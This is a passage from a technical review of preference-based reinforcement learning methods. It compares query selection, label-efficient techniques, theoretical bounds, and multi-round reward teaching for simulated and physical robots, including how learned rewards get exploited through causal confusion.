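PB² beat QPA at six of the eight budgets. With four, six or eight labels, PEBBLE also beat QPA on the open square, the kind of task that first motivated QPA. The clips were longer than in the original example, though, and QPA's scores varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of around 160 at these three budgets. Still, comparing recent clips seems risky when there are very few labels, because the first labels may point the agent in the wrong direction.

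On locomotion tasks with a perfect simulated teacher, PB² and QPA did about equally well, so there is little sign that QPA was trapped there. They differed when the teacher answered at random on close pairs. In the hardest version, it did so whenever the clips' true total rewards were within 10% of each other, such as 100 and 92. On two-legged walking, PB² then scored about 750, QPA about 400 and PEBBLE about 350. Clips from three different policies are easier to tell apart than clips from one policy, which tend to resemble each other.

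Driss and colleagues also tried replacing the bonus with an ordinary ensemble, giving each of the three agents its own reward model. If the models had captured real uncertainty about the reward, the agents should have behaved differently. But the learned rewards looked nearly the same in a navigation example, and this version performed much like QPA on locomotion tasks. This supports the suspicion that ensembles measure uncertainty poorly, which may be why the disagreement rule has had such uneven results.

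PB² has to train three policies instead of one, and all three compete for the same labels. In tests on two-legged walking, three or four policies worked best.

### Questions that people can answer

A query can be informative in theory but hard for a person to answer reliably. The PB² experiments simulate this problem with random answers, and other methods try to avoid such queries.

SENIOR picks pairs of robot-arm clips that should be easy to tell apart. It first estimates how densely the gripper's positions cluster in each clip, since a dense cluster means that the arm hardly moved. It keeps the 30% of pairs with the most movement. It then finds the main direction of movement in each clip and multiplies the two directions together:

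d = v₀ · v₁

Each *v* is a direction of length 1, so parallel movements score 1 and perpendicular ones score 0. The program picks the pairs with the lowest scores. (The technique that finds the directions, principal component analysis, gives a line with no front or back, so a score of −1 can describe the same pair of movements as a score of 1.)

SENIOR also rewards the agent for visiting unfamiliar states that resemble those in preferred clips. Adding both parts to PEBBLE raised the average success rate on the six arm tasks from 53% to 86%. Meta-Reward-Net also adjusts the reward model according to how well the resulting critic fits the labels, and adding both parts to it raised the success rate from 54% to 97%. Each part helped on its own. Ni and colleagues then took policies trained in simulation and ran them on a physical arm, 20 times per task. The stronger version of SENIOR opened a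 door in 85% of attempts, compared with 50% for PEBBLE.

Because the labels came from a simulated teacher, for which every pair is equally easy to compare, these results don't show that people find SENIOR's queries easier. The gain in simulation must come from something else. Perhaps clips with more movement contain more information about the task.

CRED, which has been tested with people, assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as path length and the distance travelled on grass. It keeps a probability distribution over the weights. To build a query, it samples several sets of weights that fit the teacher's answers so far, picks the most different ones and plans the best route for each. It then shows the teacher the pair of routes with the highest information gain. Each query therefore compares what the robot would do under two plausible guesses about what the teacher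 wants. CRED also changes the simulated environment, such as by turning grass into gravel, when that would make the comparison more informative.

Tung and colleagues had 25 people answer six queries per task with each of three methods. They told participants which behaviour to prefer so that the learned reward could be compared with the intended one. When a robot had to carry coffee without passing over electronics, the median correlation between the two rewards was 0.97 with CRED, 0.75 with random movements in random surroundings, and 0.51 with queries built around the robot's current best guess. For a delivery robot avoiding asphalt, the figures were 0.78, 0.57 and 0.38, in the same order. All these differences were statistically significant except the one between CRED and random movements in the coffee task.

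Participants rated how easy it was to choose at 6 out of 7 with CRED, 5 with the current best guess and 4.5 with random movements. They found the random movements harder to interpret, which simulation alone would not have shown. In the simulated delivery task, random movements were competitive with CRED, partly because they didn't have to reach the goal and so varied more.

Merker and colleagues make questions easier by telling people what to look for. Their robot starts from demonstrations and estimates which features the person taught well, which they neglected and which don't matter. It keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards what it learned about the neglected ones, and assumes that the irrelevant ones have weights near zero. It then chooses questions that maximise information gain, which leads it to ask about the neglected features. With each question, it names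 these features in a short message, such as a request to focus on the distance to the laptop.

Twelve people tried four versions of this system, with and without the adjusted starting belief and with and without the message. After ten queries per task, the adjustment and the message had each improved the learned reward significantly, and using both worked best. The message also made the queries easier to answer and reduced the average workload rating from about 25 to 17 out of 100. In the study, the program received a correct list of neglected features, which a real robot would have to work out.

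In simulations with one neglected feature, performance with a message directing the teacher's attention to it rose over the first few queries and then declined. The robot learned about that feature from the answers, but not how to balance it against the others. Some participants noticed the same difficulty. One was unsure how much priority to give the named feature, and another liked weighing all the features together.

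CRED and *Asking Smarter Questions* both rely on a short list of known features, and neither tests its queries inside a replay-buffer learner with a neural reward model. In such a learner, planning a route for each plausible reward takes far longer because it means training a new policy each time. PB² comes closest to training a policy for each plausible reward, but its agents all pursue the same learned reward with different bonuses.

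## How can an agent learn with fewer labels and fewer environment steps?

The answer to a query carries at most about one bit of information, however well the program picks the pair. Several methods therefore use information that requires no extra work from the teacher. It can come from unlabelled clips, further exploration, the environment's response to actions, or data and formulas that existed before training began. Most of these methods build on PEBBLE, so it is the natural baseline.

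### Clips that nobody has labelled

Park, Seo and colleagues (2022), in *SURF*, use the reward model's own predictions as extra labels. At each feedback session, the program draws ten unlabelled pairs from the replay buffer for every pair the teacher labels, or a hundred if the total budget is below 1,000 labels. If the reward model gives one clip of a pair a probability above a threshold, usually 0.99, that prediction becomes a pseudo-label. The training loss is then

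loss = loss on the teacher's labels + λ × loss on the pseudo-labels

where λ is 1 in the main experiments.

A probability of 0.99 corresponds to a gap of 4.6 between the two summed rewards. A single pseudo-label hardly changes the model at that point, because the derivative for each step is only 0.99 − 1 = −0.01. But each batch contains four times as many unlabelled pairs as labelled ones, and together they widen already large gaps. If the model assigns high probability to the wrong preference, pseudo-labels reinforce the mistake until the teacher happens to correct it. In tests on two-legged walking, performance dropped when the threshold was only 0.95.

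SURF also gets more training pairs from each real label by temporal cropping. The teacher compares two 60-step clips, and the program cuts a random piece of 45 to 55 steps from each and keeps the teacher's answer. The two pieces can start at different points, but they have the same length because the Bradley-Terry formula compares sums. One label yields 1,441 pairs of pieces, although they overlap heavily. This method assumes that the teacher would give the same answer for slightly shifted clips. That assumption would be wrong if the answer depended on the last few steps, for example because the robot arm dropped an object.

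With 400 labels, a robot arm trained with SURF opened a window almost every time, as often as one trained on the true reward. With PEBBLE, it succeeded about half the time. Park and colleagues estimate that PEBBLE needs about six times as many labels for this task, but they took PEBBLE's figure of 2,500 labels from its original experiments and did not rerun them. On two-legged walking, pseudo-labels and cropping each helped, and the gain was largest with 50 or 100 labels.

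The benefit has not carried over to every test. In the QPA experiments, SURF beat PEBBLE on only three of nine tasks.

### Exploring where the reward is uncertain

PEBBLE's exploration phase ends before the teacher answers any queries. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, keep the agent exploring afterwards. Their method, RUNE, adds a bonus for actions on which the ensemble of reward models disagrees:

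reward = average prediction + β × standard deviation of the predictions

Suppose three models predict 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 for one action, and −0.2, 0.3 and 0.8 for another. Both averages are 0.3, but the standard deviations are 0.08 and 0.41. With β at its starting value of 0.05, the bonuses are 0.004 and 0.020. The agent therefore favors the second action, and clips of it enter the buffer, so the teacher may be asked about them. Because the bonus is small, it mostly affects the choice between actions of similar predicted value.

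β shrinks during training, so that the agent gradually concentrates on the task. Liang's group tried decay rates that halve it about every 700, 7,000 or 70,000 steps. Each time the program refits the reward models, it relabels the buffer with both the new average and the new standard deviation. Without the second update, old transitions would keep attracting the agent to behaviour that the teacher had already judged.

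RUNE never did worse than PEBBLE in the reported results on six robot-arm tasks, but PEBBLE already succeeded at least 80% of the time on five of them. Two of the larger gains, each from 80% to 100%, came on sweeping an object into a hole with 10,000 labels and closing a door with 500. In both cases, PEBBLE's standard deviation over five runs was 40 percentage points, which is what four perfect runs and one complete failure would give, so each gain may be due to a single failed PEBBLE run. RUNE also raised an on-policy learner's success rate at pressing a button from 35% to 51% with 10,000 labels.

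Liang and colleagues also tried bonuses for unfamiliar states and for transitions that a model of the environment predicted poorly. These sped up PEBBLE too, though less than RUNE did. Some of RUNE's advantage may therefore come from exploring for longer.

### Using the critic to correct the reward

Meta-Reward-Net, a method from 2022, uses a two-level optimisation to adjust the reward according to the critic it produces. At the inner level, the critic takes a training step on the current reward. At the outer level, the method measures how well the updated critic's Q-values predict the teacher's choices, then differentiates through the critic's update to find which change in the reward would have improved those predictions.

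Like the regret formula, this check accounts for the state the agent is in when a clip ends. The drawback is that the learner now influences the reward it is trained on. In *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2023) warn that the policy could bias the reward this way and say the risk needs more study.

### Learning how the environment responds

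Metcalf and colleagues propose REED, which uses the fact that every transition records what an action led to. A standard reward model learns only from labelled clips and scores each state and action without information about what comes next. If two actions both make the robot fall, the model may need separate labels to learn that each is bad.

REED trains part of the reward network on a second task, which needs no labels:

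1. One network turns the state into a list of numbers, and another does the same for the action.
2. A third network combines the two lists into a single representation.
3. A simple layer uses this representation to predict the list of numbers for the next state.
4. Training brings the prediction closer to the list that the first network produces for the actual next state.

The reward is then a linear function of the representation from step 2. The program trains the representation on all the transitions in the buffer, and the labels only have to determine how the reward depends on it. The program does this training before it selects each set of queries.

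Step 4 has a trivial solution in which the first network gives every state the same list of numbers, making each prediction perfect but the representation useless. This happened often on robot-arm tasks, where successive observations look very similar. A contrastive version of REED avoids the problem by training the network to pick out the true next state from a set of states, which is impossible if they all have the same representation.

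Metcalf and colleagues compared REED with PEBBLE and three of its successors on the same tasks, with the same numbers of labels and ten runs each. The table shows results for the contrastive version of REED. Each figure is an agent's reward as a percentage of the reward earned by an agent trained on the true reward, averaged over all of training.

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | SURF | RUNE | Meta-Reward-Net | REED |
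|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 50 | 21 | 47 | 23 | 38 | 62 |
| Two-legged walking | 500 | 74 | 78 | 76 | 77 | 90 |
| Four-legged walking | 50 | 38 | 48 | 44 | 83 | 31 |
| Four-legged walking | 500 | 56 | 80 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| Running cheetah | 50 | 35 | 55 | 32 | 38 | 70 |
| Running cheetah | 500 | 86 | 56 | 61 | 80 | 94 |
| Pressing a button | 2,500 | 37 | 40 | 22 | 35 | 49 |
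| Pressing a button | 10,000 | 66 | 68 | 45 | 59 | 65 |
| Sweeping into a hole | 2,500 | 15 | 25 | 16 | 22 | 21 |
| Sweeping into a hole | 10,000 | 28 | 48 | 29 | 28 | 47 |
| Average | | 46 | 55 | 46 | 57 | 64 |

REED had the best average, but no method was best in every case. Meta-Reward-Net was far ahead on four-legged walking with 50 labels, where contrastive REED did worse than PEBBLE. RUNE gained nothing on average. Many of the standard deviations are around 20 percentage points, so the smaller differences are unreliable. REED's inventors ran the test and kept the other methods' original settings instead of tuning them for these budgets.

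Metcalf's group reports that REED with 50 labels performs as well as existing methods with 500 on the three locomotion tasks. Against PEBBLE, their results fully support this only for four-legged walking, and only for the version of REED without the contrastive objective, which scored 65% with 50 labels. On the other two tasks, REED with 50 labels came fairly close to PEBBLE with 500 but did not match it.

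There is better evidence that the gain comes from knowledge of the environment. A control experiment replaced REED's extra task for the reward network with one based on altered images. On two-legged walking, the replacement helped a great deal with 1,000 labels but made almost no difference with 50, while REED helped in both cases.

### Data that is known to be bad

*Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muslimani and Taylor, 2025) introduces SDP, a method that trains the reward model on bad behaviour before the teacher answers any queries. Such behaviour is easy to produce, because a robot that moves at random rarely does anything useful. SDP labels 50,000 transitions from a random policy with the lowest reward the environment can give, such as 0, and trains the reward model to predict that value.

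The same transitions then go into the replay buffer, and the agent acts and trains for a short time before the first queries. This second stage changes the agent's behaviour so that the teacher does not label random movements that the model already scores as bad. In tests with teachers who score clips instead of comparing them, leaving out either stage worsened the results.

Some random movements deserve more than the lowest reward, so a few of these labels are wrong. Muslimani and Taylor measured the resulting error and found it small, though it would be larger if the data contained a lot of competent behaviour.

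In tests on nine tasks, with a simulated teacher and five runs each, adding SDP to PEBBLE, SURF, RUNE and Meta-Reward-Net significantly improved either final performance or learning speed in 23 of the 36 combinations of algorithm and task. It never made either significantly worse. With two measures per combination and a 5% significance threshold, chance alone would produce about two favourable results. SDP also beat PEBBLE in a study with 16 people, who gave 40 labels for swinging up a pendulum or 48 for balancing a pole on a cart.

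SDP saves labels but not necessarily environment steps. PEBBLE explores for about 10,000 steps before its first query, whereas collecting SDP's data takes 50,000 unless someone already has it. The data can come from a related task, though. Transitions from a robot learning to stand worked about as well for teaching it to walk as random walking data did. (Labels from other tasks can help too: Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, train a reward model on many tasks so that it adapts quickly to a new one.)

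### A rough formula as a starting point

A formula that is too crude to train an agent by itself can still contain useful information. *Residual Reward Models* keeps such a formula fixed and learns a correction from the labels:

reward = r₀(s, a) + r′(s, a, r₀)

Here r₀ is the formula's value, rescaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and r′ is a neural network whose output lies between −1 and 1. The Bradley-Terry formula uses their sum, r₀ + r′.

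Suppose r₀ favours the first of two 50-step clips by a total of 3, which implies a 95% chance that the teacher prefers it, but the teacher picks the second. Lowering r′ by 0.03 on each step of the first clip and raising it by 0.03 on each step of the second makes the odds even. Small corrections can therefore change the ranking, and larger ones can override most of the formula. In one test, the researchers reversed the sign of r₀, so it rewarded the opposite of the task. Agents trained on r₀ alone learned nothing, but with the correction they still reached a 100% success rate.

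The experiments used three kinds of starting reward: simple distance formulas, code written by the language model GPT-5, and a reward inferred from 50 demonstrations. In button-pressing, adding a separate correction to the network trained on demonstrations raised success to 100%, while continuing to train that network on preferences stalled at 20%.

Agents on the robot-arm tasks usually received 50 labels every 5,000 steps, or 5,000 labels in total. With only five labels every 5,000 steps, or 500 in total, PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60%, while agents with a distance formula or GPT-5's code still succeeded at least 85% of the time. The method also outperformed PEBBLE in an experiment where volunteers gave the labels.

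Policies trained this way in simulation also worked on a physical arm. After 600,000 simulated steps, the arm picked up a block and carried it to a target in 85% of attempts, while PEBBLE's policy never succeeded. However, the starting formula was the distance between hand and block, and the hidden reward behind the simulated labels also depended on that distance, so the designers had in effect given the agent part of the reward it was supposed to learn. This is reasonable when the designers know part of the reward, but it helps less with tasks such as the backflip, where a good formula is hard to write.

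### Planning with a learned model of the environment

All the methods so far learn about an action's consequences by taking it. In *UBP2*, Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026) train a network to predict the next state, so the agent can test a sequence of actions without using environment steps. UBP2 needs neither the human demonstrations nor the pretrained environment model that MoP-RL, an earlier model-based method, required.

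Before each step, the program draws 512 sequences of 7 or 11 actions and simulates their results. It keeps the best 64, draws new sequences close to them, and repeats this for six rounds. The agent takes the first action of the resulting plan, and then planning starts again. Each sequence of *H* actions gets the score

score = sum over steps of γᵗ·(r̂ + λ₁·u₁ + λ₂·u₂) + γᴴ·(Q + λ₃·u₃)

where r̂ is the predicted reward and Q is the estimated value of what follows the plan. The terms u₁, u₂ and u₃ measure uncertainty about the reward, the next state and the Q-value, and the program tunes their weights λ during training. RUNE's bonus resembles u₁, but RUNE only finds out that an action is uncertain once the agent is in a position to take it. UBP2 can plan a route to an uncertain situation several steps ahead. When the labels run out, the agent stops planning and follows an ordinary policy trained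 alongside.

On ten robot-arm tasks, UBP2's success rate averaged 76% over a million training steps, compared with 61% for RUNE and 62% for Meta-Reward-Net. Nabail and colleagues did not report results for PEBBLE.

The environment model alone did not produce this gain. A version that planned without any uncertainty bonuses and chose its queries in a standard way averaged 63%, about the same as the methods without an environment model. Removing only the bonus for uncertain rewards lowered the average slightly, to 75.5%. Removing the bonus for uncertain next states lowered it to 70%, and returning to standard queries lowered it to 69%. These tests suggest that exploring the environment's behaviour helped more than exploring the reward, although they used only five runs per task.

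UBP2 simulates thousands of action sequences before every step, so it needs less experience in the environment but more computation. It also did worse than a model-free method on the cheetah running task when learning from images.

### Why the reported gains are hard to compare

The next table gives one result for each method. The figures for Meta-Reward-Net come from Metcalf's tests, and the others come from each method's own paper.

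| Method | Task | Labels | Baseline | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SURF | Opening a window | 400 | PEBBLE, about 50% success | About 100% |
| RUNE | Unlocking a door | 2,500 | PEBBLE, 64% success | 80% |
| Meta-Reward-Net | Four-legged walking | 50 | PEBBLE, 38% of true-reward score | 83% |
| REED | Two-legged walking | 50 | PEBBLE, 21% of true-reward score | 62% |
| SDP | Nine tasks | Varied by task | Four methods | Better in 23 of 36 cases |
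| Residual reward | Robot-arm tasks | 500 | PEBBLE, below 60% success | At least 85% |
| UBP2 | Ten robot-arm tasks | 500 to 10,000 | RUNE, 61% success | 76% |

These rows can't be used to rank the methods, because the tasks, budgets and measures differ. Even the results for the baseline, PEBBLE, vary between papers. On sweeping an object into a hole with 10,000 labels, Liang's group reports a final success rate of 80% for PEBBLE, while Metcalf's group reports 28% of the true-reward score. The figures differ partly because the second averages over all of training, including the early period when the agent could do nothing.

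The number of runs also varies, from five per task for SURF, RUNE and SDP to ten or fifteen for UBP2. The residual reward and UBP2 papers report an average that leaves out the best and worst quarters of the runs. This average is more stable, but it can hide occasional complete failures like those that lowered some of PEBBLE's scores in the RUNE experiments.

The sources of information are probably at least partly independent, because SDP improved all four methods it was added to, and a residual reward improved both SURF and Meta-Reward-Net. Nobody has tested all of them together, so it is unclear how far the gains add up.

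### What has been proved

None of the experiments shows how many labels a new task will need. Theorists have tried to answer that question, but under much simpler conditions. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of *d* known features, and that the teacher compares whole attempts at the task exactly as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. They also assume access to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm that can find a nearly optimal policy for any reward.

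Each round of their basic algorithm has four steps:

1. It finds the feature weights that best fit all the labels so far.
2. It draws a random set of weights near that estimate.
3. The ordinary algorithm finds a good policy for the random weights.
4. The teacher compares one attempt by this policy with one by the previous policy.

The randomness in step 2 makes the agent explore. Suppose the features are speed and height, and the attempts compared so far have differed only in speed. The labels then provide little information about height, so its weight varies widely from one draw to the next. Some of the resulting policies make the agent crouch and others make it stand tall, so the teacher can compare attempts that differ in height.

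The main result limits the total regret over *T* rounds, here meaning how far the attempted policies fall short of the best one, added up over all the rounds. With probability at least 1 − δ,

total regret ≤ C·√(κ·d³·T·log³(dT/δ))

where C is a constant. The total grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average shortfall shrinks towards zero. Ignoring the logarithm, halving the average takes four times as many comparisons. Doubling the number of features takes eight times as many to reach the same average.

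The factor κ is larger when the most one-sided comparisons reveal less about the size of the gap in total reward between two attempts. If the largest possible gap is 10, κ is about 22,000. With rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the gap can reach 200, which makes κ about 10⁸⁷. The bound therefore describes how the number of labels needed grows with the difficulty of the problem, but it can't be used in practice to decide how many to collect.

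Some earlier algorithms have bounds that grow more slowly with the number of features, *d*, but they choose policies by maximising an exploration bonus, which is computationally intractable even in small environments. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues' algorithm avoids this maximisation. Compared with an earlier randomised algorithm, it reduces the bound's dependence on *d* from d³ to d^1.5 and does not require the environment to be linear.

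The basic algorithm needs an answer in every round. A second version first collects a batch of attempts, then selects the comparisons that should narrow down the weights the most. It selects them using optimal experimental design, a statistical method for choosing measurements. Several people can label a batch at the same time. In experiments, this version performed about as well as the first with far fewer queries.

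These results count comparisons but not the environment steps that the ordinary algorithm uses to find a policy for each new reward. A reduction that Wang and colleagues published in 2023 has a similar structure. It converts preference learning into ordinary reward-based learning and guarantees a nearly optimal policy if a suitable ordinary algorithm exists. Schlaginhaufen's group points out that the reduction does not choose informative queries or lower the number of labels.

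Nabail and colleagues instead bound regret in terms of the number of episodes the agent spends in the environment. The average shortfall again approaches zero, as long as the critic's errors don't accumulate too quickly. They assume that the planner always finds the best plan, and that the environment and the reward are smooth enough for a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an exact measure of its own uncertainty. They also assume an accurate estimate of uncertainty about the reward, and don't show how many labels it would take to get one.

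Deep networks break most of these assumptions. With fixed features, finding the best weights is a convex problem that standard methods can solve reliably. A neural reward model learns its features at the same time as the reward, so these methods are no longer guaranteed to find the best weights, and *d* has no clear equivalent. Soft actor-critic can serve as the ordinary algorithm, but it isn't guaranteed to find a nearly optimal policy for every reward the model might produce. The UBP2 paper acknowledges that the network ensembles it uses in place of Gaussian processes may measure uncertainty less accurately. The PB² experiments give reason for concern, since three separately trained reward models ended up almost identical.

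## How are new skills taught, and why does it take several rounds?

Teaching a skill takes several rounds mainly because a teacher can only judge what the agent has already done, and at first the agent has done very little. Each batch of labels changes the agent's behaviour, and the teacher then needs to label the new behaviour.

Suppose a teacher wants a robot arm to put a green block on top of a red one. In the first clips, the arm moves at random and both blocks stay in place. The teacher can only favor partial progress, so they prefer clips in which the gripper comes near the green block. The reward model learns to give higher rewards when the gripper is closer to the block, and the policy learns to reach it.

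The arm now spends most of its time in states that the first labels barely covered. It touches the block, pushes it and occasionally grips it. The reward model may score hovering beside the block as highly as holding it, because the gripper is close either way, and then the agent gets no extra reward for gripping. The next queries include clips of both hovering and holding. The teacher prefers the clips with a grip, and refitting the model on these labels corrects the error. Similar errors are likely when the arm first lifts the block and when it first lets go.

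*Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* describes this as a difficulty with any multi-stage task. For example, people can't give feedback on where a robot should move an object until the robot has learned to grasp it.

Relabelling makes data from early rounds more useful. If the arm gripped the block once by accident in the first round, the first reward model may have given that moment no special reward. A later model gives it more, so the critic can learn from a grip that happened long before anyone asked about gripping.

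### Skills that people taught with PEBBLE

Lee and colleagues taught several simulated robots by giving the labels themselves. Teaching a cart to swing a pole took 50 queries, as did teaching a hopping robot to do a backflip. Teaching a four-legged robot to wave a front leg took 200. They could also choose details such as which leg the robot waved or which way it spun. Each clip lasted one second, and no skill took more than an hour of a person's time.

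The 2017 backflip took about 900 labels, far more than the 50 for this flip, but the comparison is only rough because neither flip had a score and the two experiments used different software and different teachers.

With another 200 queries, the two-legged walker learned to use both legs, unlike the agent that had reached the benchmark's maximum score using only one. These experiments are demonstrations, without independent judges or a count of failed attempts, but they show that a few hundred labels can be enough to teach a skill that the teacher recognises on sight.

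### A robot arm that keeps everything it has done

PEBBLE starts each skill with an empty replay buffer. Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, describe a system at the AI company DeepMind that keeps a physical arm's experience permanently and reuses it for every new task. It works in a cycle of five stages:

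1. The arm gathers experience. A person controls it remotely, or it follows a simple script or an earlier policy. The recordings go into a permanent store.
2. People judge some of the recordings for the new task.
3. A reward model learns from these judgements and computes a reward for every moment in the store.
4. An agent trains on the store alone, while the arm stands still.
5. The arm runs the new policy and people evaluate it. The new recordings join the store, and the cycle can start again.

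The judgements in stage 2 are called reward sketches. A person moves through a video of one attempt and draws a curve between 0 and 1 to show how close the robot is to finishing the task. Only frames in which the task is complete get values at the top of the scale. One person can label hundreds of frames a minute this way.

A sketch therefore scores every frame instead of comparing two clips. Cabi's annotators agreed on which moments of an attempt were better, but not on the overall scale. The reward model therefore learns mainly from comparisons between frames of the same attempt. If the sketch rates one frame more than 0.2 above another, the loss is

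ranking loss = max(0, r̂(worse frame) − r̂(better frame) + 0.1)

Suppose a person sketched rewards of 0.3 and 0.6 for two frames, and the model predicts 0.50 and 0.45. The predicted order is wrong, and the loss is 0.50 − 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.15. Unlike the Bradley-Terry loss, this loss falls to zero once the model scores the better frame at least 0.1 higher.

A second loss teaches the model what counts as finished:

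success loss = max(0, 0.9 − r̂) for frames sketched above 0.85

success loss = max(0, r̂ − 0.7) for frames sketched below 0.85

The total loss is the ranking loss plus ten times the success loss. An attempt of 200 frames contains 19,900 pairs, although many are too close in score to count.

### Old recordings, new task

For the task of stacking a green object on a red one, people sketched rewards for 1,201 attempts, about 3% of the 37,900 in the store. The stacking reward model then scored all 193 hours of recordings, including attempts at other tasks and random movements. PEBBLE also relabels stored data when its reward model changes, but here the task has changed too.

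Much of the store has little to do with any one task, so each training batch takes 75% of its data from the whole store and 25% from attempts at the target task. Stacking attempts made up about 29% of the store, so they filled roughly 46% of each batch.

Cabi and colleagues tested the final policies on the physical arm from ten fixed starting positions per condition. The "hard" condition had more varied objects, and the "unseen" condition had green objects that were not in the training data. The table gives success rates in percent.

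| Training | Lift, normal | Lift, hard | Lift, unseen | Stack, normal | Stack, hard | Stack, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole store | 80 | 80 | 50 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Without random movements | 80 | 70 | 20 | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| Only the target task | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Whole store, ordinary critic | 30 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

With ten starting positions, a difference of 10 percentage points may come from a single attempt, but the collapse without data from other tasks is far too large to explain that way. Cabi and colleagues suggest that variety in the data matters more than having attempts at the target task. An agent that never tries its actions during training has to learn from stored data which ones fail, and a set of similar attempts contains few examples of actions that fail.

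The last row is for a version of the system whose critic predicts only the average return instead of a distribution of possible returns. A separate agent, trained with 585 sketched attempts, learned to lift a cloth and succeeded in 74% of 50 trials.

### Correcting "delusions"

The first reward model for a task was rarely good enough. People began by sketching demonstrations, so the model was trained mostly on competent behaviour, and the first policies learned undesired behaviour that it scored highly. Cabi and colleagues call these scoring errors delusions. To fix one, an annotator sketched some of the attempts in which it appeared, and the team trained a new reward model and a new policy. They usually repeated this two or three times per task before the reward model's predictions were satisfactory.

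The stacking policy improved in stages as data was added. An agent trained on about 82% of the eventual data picked up the green block and dropped it. The next agent, trained on 94%, tried to place the green block on the red one, and the agent trained on all the data succeeded. The last 18% made a large difference, probably because much of it showed the robot failing at the stage it had just reached.

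The team also tried having a person correct the reward model while the agent was learning to insert a USB key into a computer. Training used no data from other tasks. It began with 100 sketched demonstrations, and the annotator added about 65 more sketches along the way. In three repeats, the average success rate passed 80% within eight hours.

Cabi and colleagues say that sketching would be hard for walking, which repeats the same movements and has no end point, and for any task in which speed matters. Pairwise comparisons don't have this problem, as the walking and backflip experiments show.

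### Why accurate predictions don't prevent exploitation

The extra rounds would be unnecessary if a reward model were ready to use once it correctly predicted labels it had not seen. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested this idea on three simulated robot-arm tasks in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They trained each reward model on 52,326 labels from a simulated teacher, then kept it fixed while they trained a policy on it.

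| Task | Accuracy on held-out labels | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

The feeding task shows how a reward model can be accurate on most of the recorded attempts but wrong elsewhere. The true reward is higher when the spoon is closer to the mouth, and in nearly all the recorded attempts the spoon approached from the front. Let *d* be the spoon's position in centimetres, positive in front of the mouth and negative behind it. At 10, 5 and 0, the correct reward −|d| and the incorrect reward −d both give −10, −5 and 0, so comparisons between these positions cannot distinguish the two rewards. At 15 centimetres behind the mouth, the correct reward is −15 and the incorrect one is +15. The model had learned something close to the incorrect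 reward, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

The held-out labels couldn't reveal the error because they came from the same kind of attempts as the training labels. Training the policy to maximise the learned reward leads it to states that neither set contains. Tien and colleagues call this error causal confusion, meaning that the reward model relies on a feature that accompanies good behaviour in the data but doesn't make it good.

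The bad policy came from optimizing the learned reward, not merely from poor training. In the feeding task, it scored 277 under the learned reward, while a policy trained on the true reward scored only 124.

Irrelevant inputs made the problem worse. In the reaching task, the true reward depends on the distance to the target and the effort used, but the model also received joint speeds as input. In the training data, higher joint speeds were slightly correlated with higher reward. If the model adds 0.01 to the reward for each unit of speed, its accuracy hardly changes on training clips whose speeds differ by only one or two units, but a robot spinning at 200 units would earn 2 per step from speed alone. In the experiment, the robot folded its arm and spun. Removing the irrelevant inputs greatly improved its performance, but did not fix the feeding task, where the model's error involved a relevant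 input.

More labels of the same kind helped feeding much more than reaching. Increasing the number of labels from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate from 6% to 60% on feeding, but only from 4% to 10% on reaching, where the average true reward fell. A noisier simulated teacher sharply reduced the policies' performance, even though accuracy on held-out labels stayed high. Penalising the agent for straying from the training data also failed, because the agent exploited the penalty.

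So far this agrees with the results from frozen reward models on Atari, and the obvious remedy is to label what the new policy does. Tien and colleagues tried that too, repeating the process 50 times. Each time, they took ten attempts from the latest policy, compared them with one another and with the earlier attempts, and updated the reward model and the policy. The policies still performed poorly, even though the reward model's accuracy remained high.

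This seems to conflict with Cabi's result, where delusions disappeared after two or three repeats. Differences between the experiments could explain it. Cabi's annotators looked for the delusion and marked the frames where it occurred, whereas Tien's program compared whole attempts, which doesn't show which moment was at fault. Tien's group also continued training the old reward model, which may have kept its early mistakes. Their test used a simulated teacher and they describe it as preliminary, but it suggests that more rounds don't guarantee a correct reward. Watching what the new policy does after each round is a useful check.

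### Do later skills need fewer labels?

DeepMind's arm needed less new experience for each task because it could reuse old recordings, but people still had to sketch rewards for hundreds of attempts per task. In the few-shot paper, Hejna and Sadigh instead reuse what the reward model has learned from earlier tasks. Opening a door has something in common with opening a drawer, so a model that has learned the rewards for many related tasks should need only a few labels to learn another.

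Their method uses a technique called model-agnostic meta-learning, which searches for good starting weights ψ for the reward network:

minimise the sum over earlier tasks of L(ψ − α·∇L(ψ, Dᵢ), Dᵢ)

Here Dᵢ is the set of labels for task *i*, L is the usual preference loss and α is a step size. The expression in the inner brackets is the network after one training step on that task. The goal is therefore to find weights that become accurate after a small adjustment, even if they aren't accurate for any task beforehand.

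On a new task, the agent learns much as in PEBBLE, but without the exploration phase. After each set of queries, the program returns the reward model to its starting weights and adapts it to all the labels collected so far. Agents trained without this reset did worse, but still generally beat PEBBLE.

Hejna and Sadigh trained on ten robot-arm tasks and tested on six others, with a twentieth of the largest number of labels used in the original PEBBLE experiments. Their agents solved almost all the tasks nearly every time, while PEBBLE learned nothing useful from so few labels. On a simulated cheetah that had to run at a particular speed, about 100 labels were enough for their method, while PEBBLE did worse even with 1,000.

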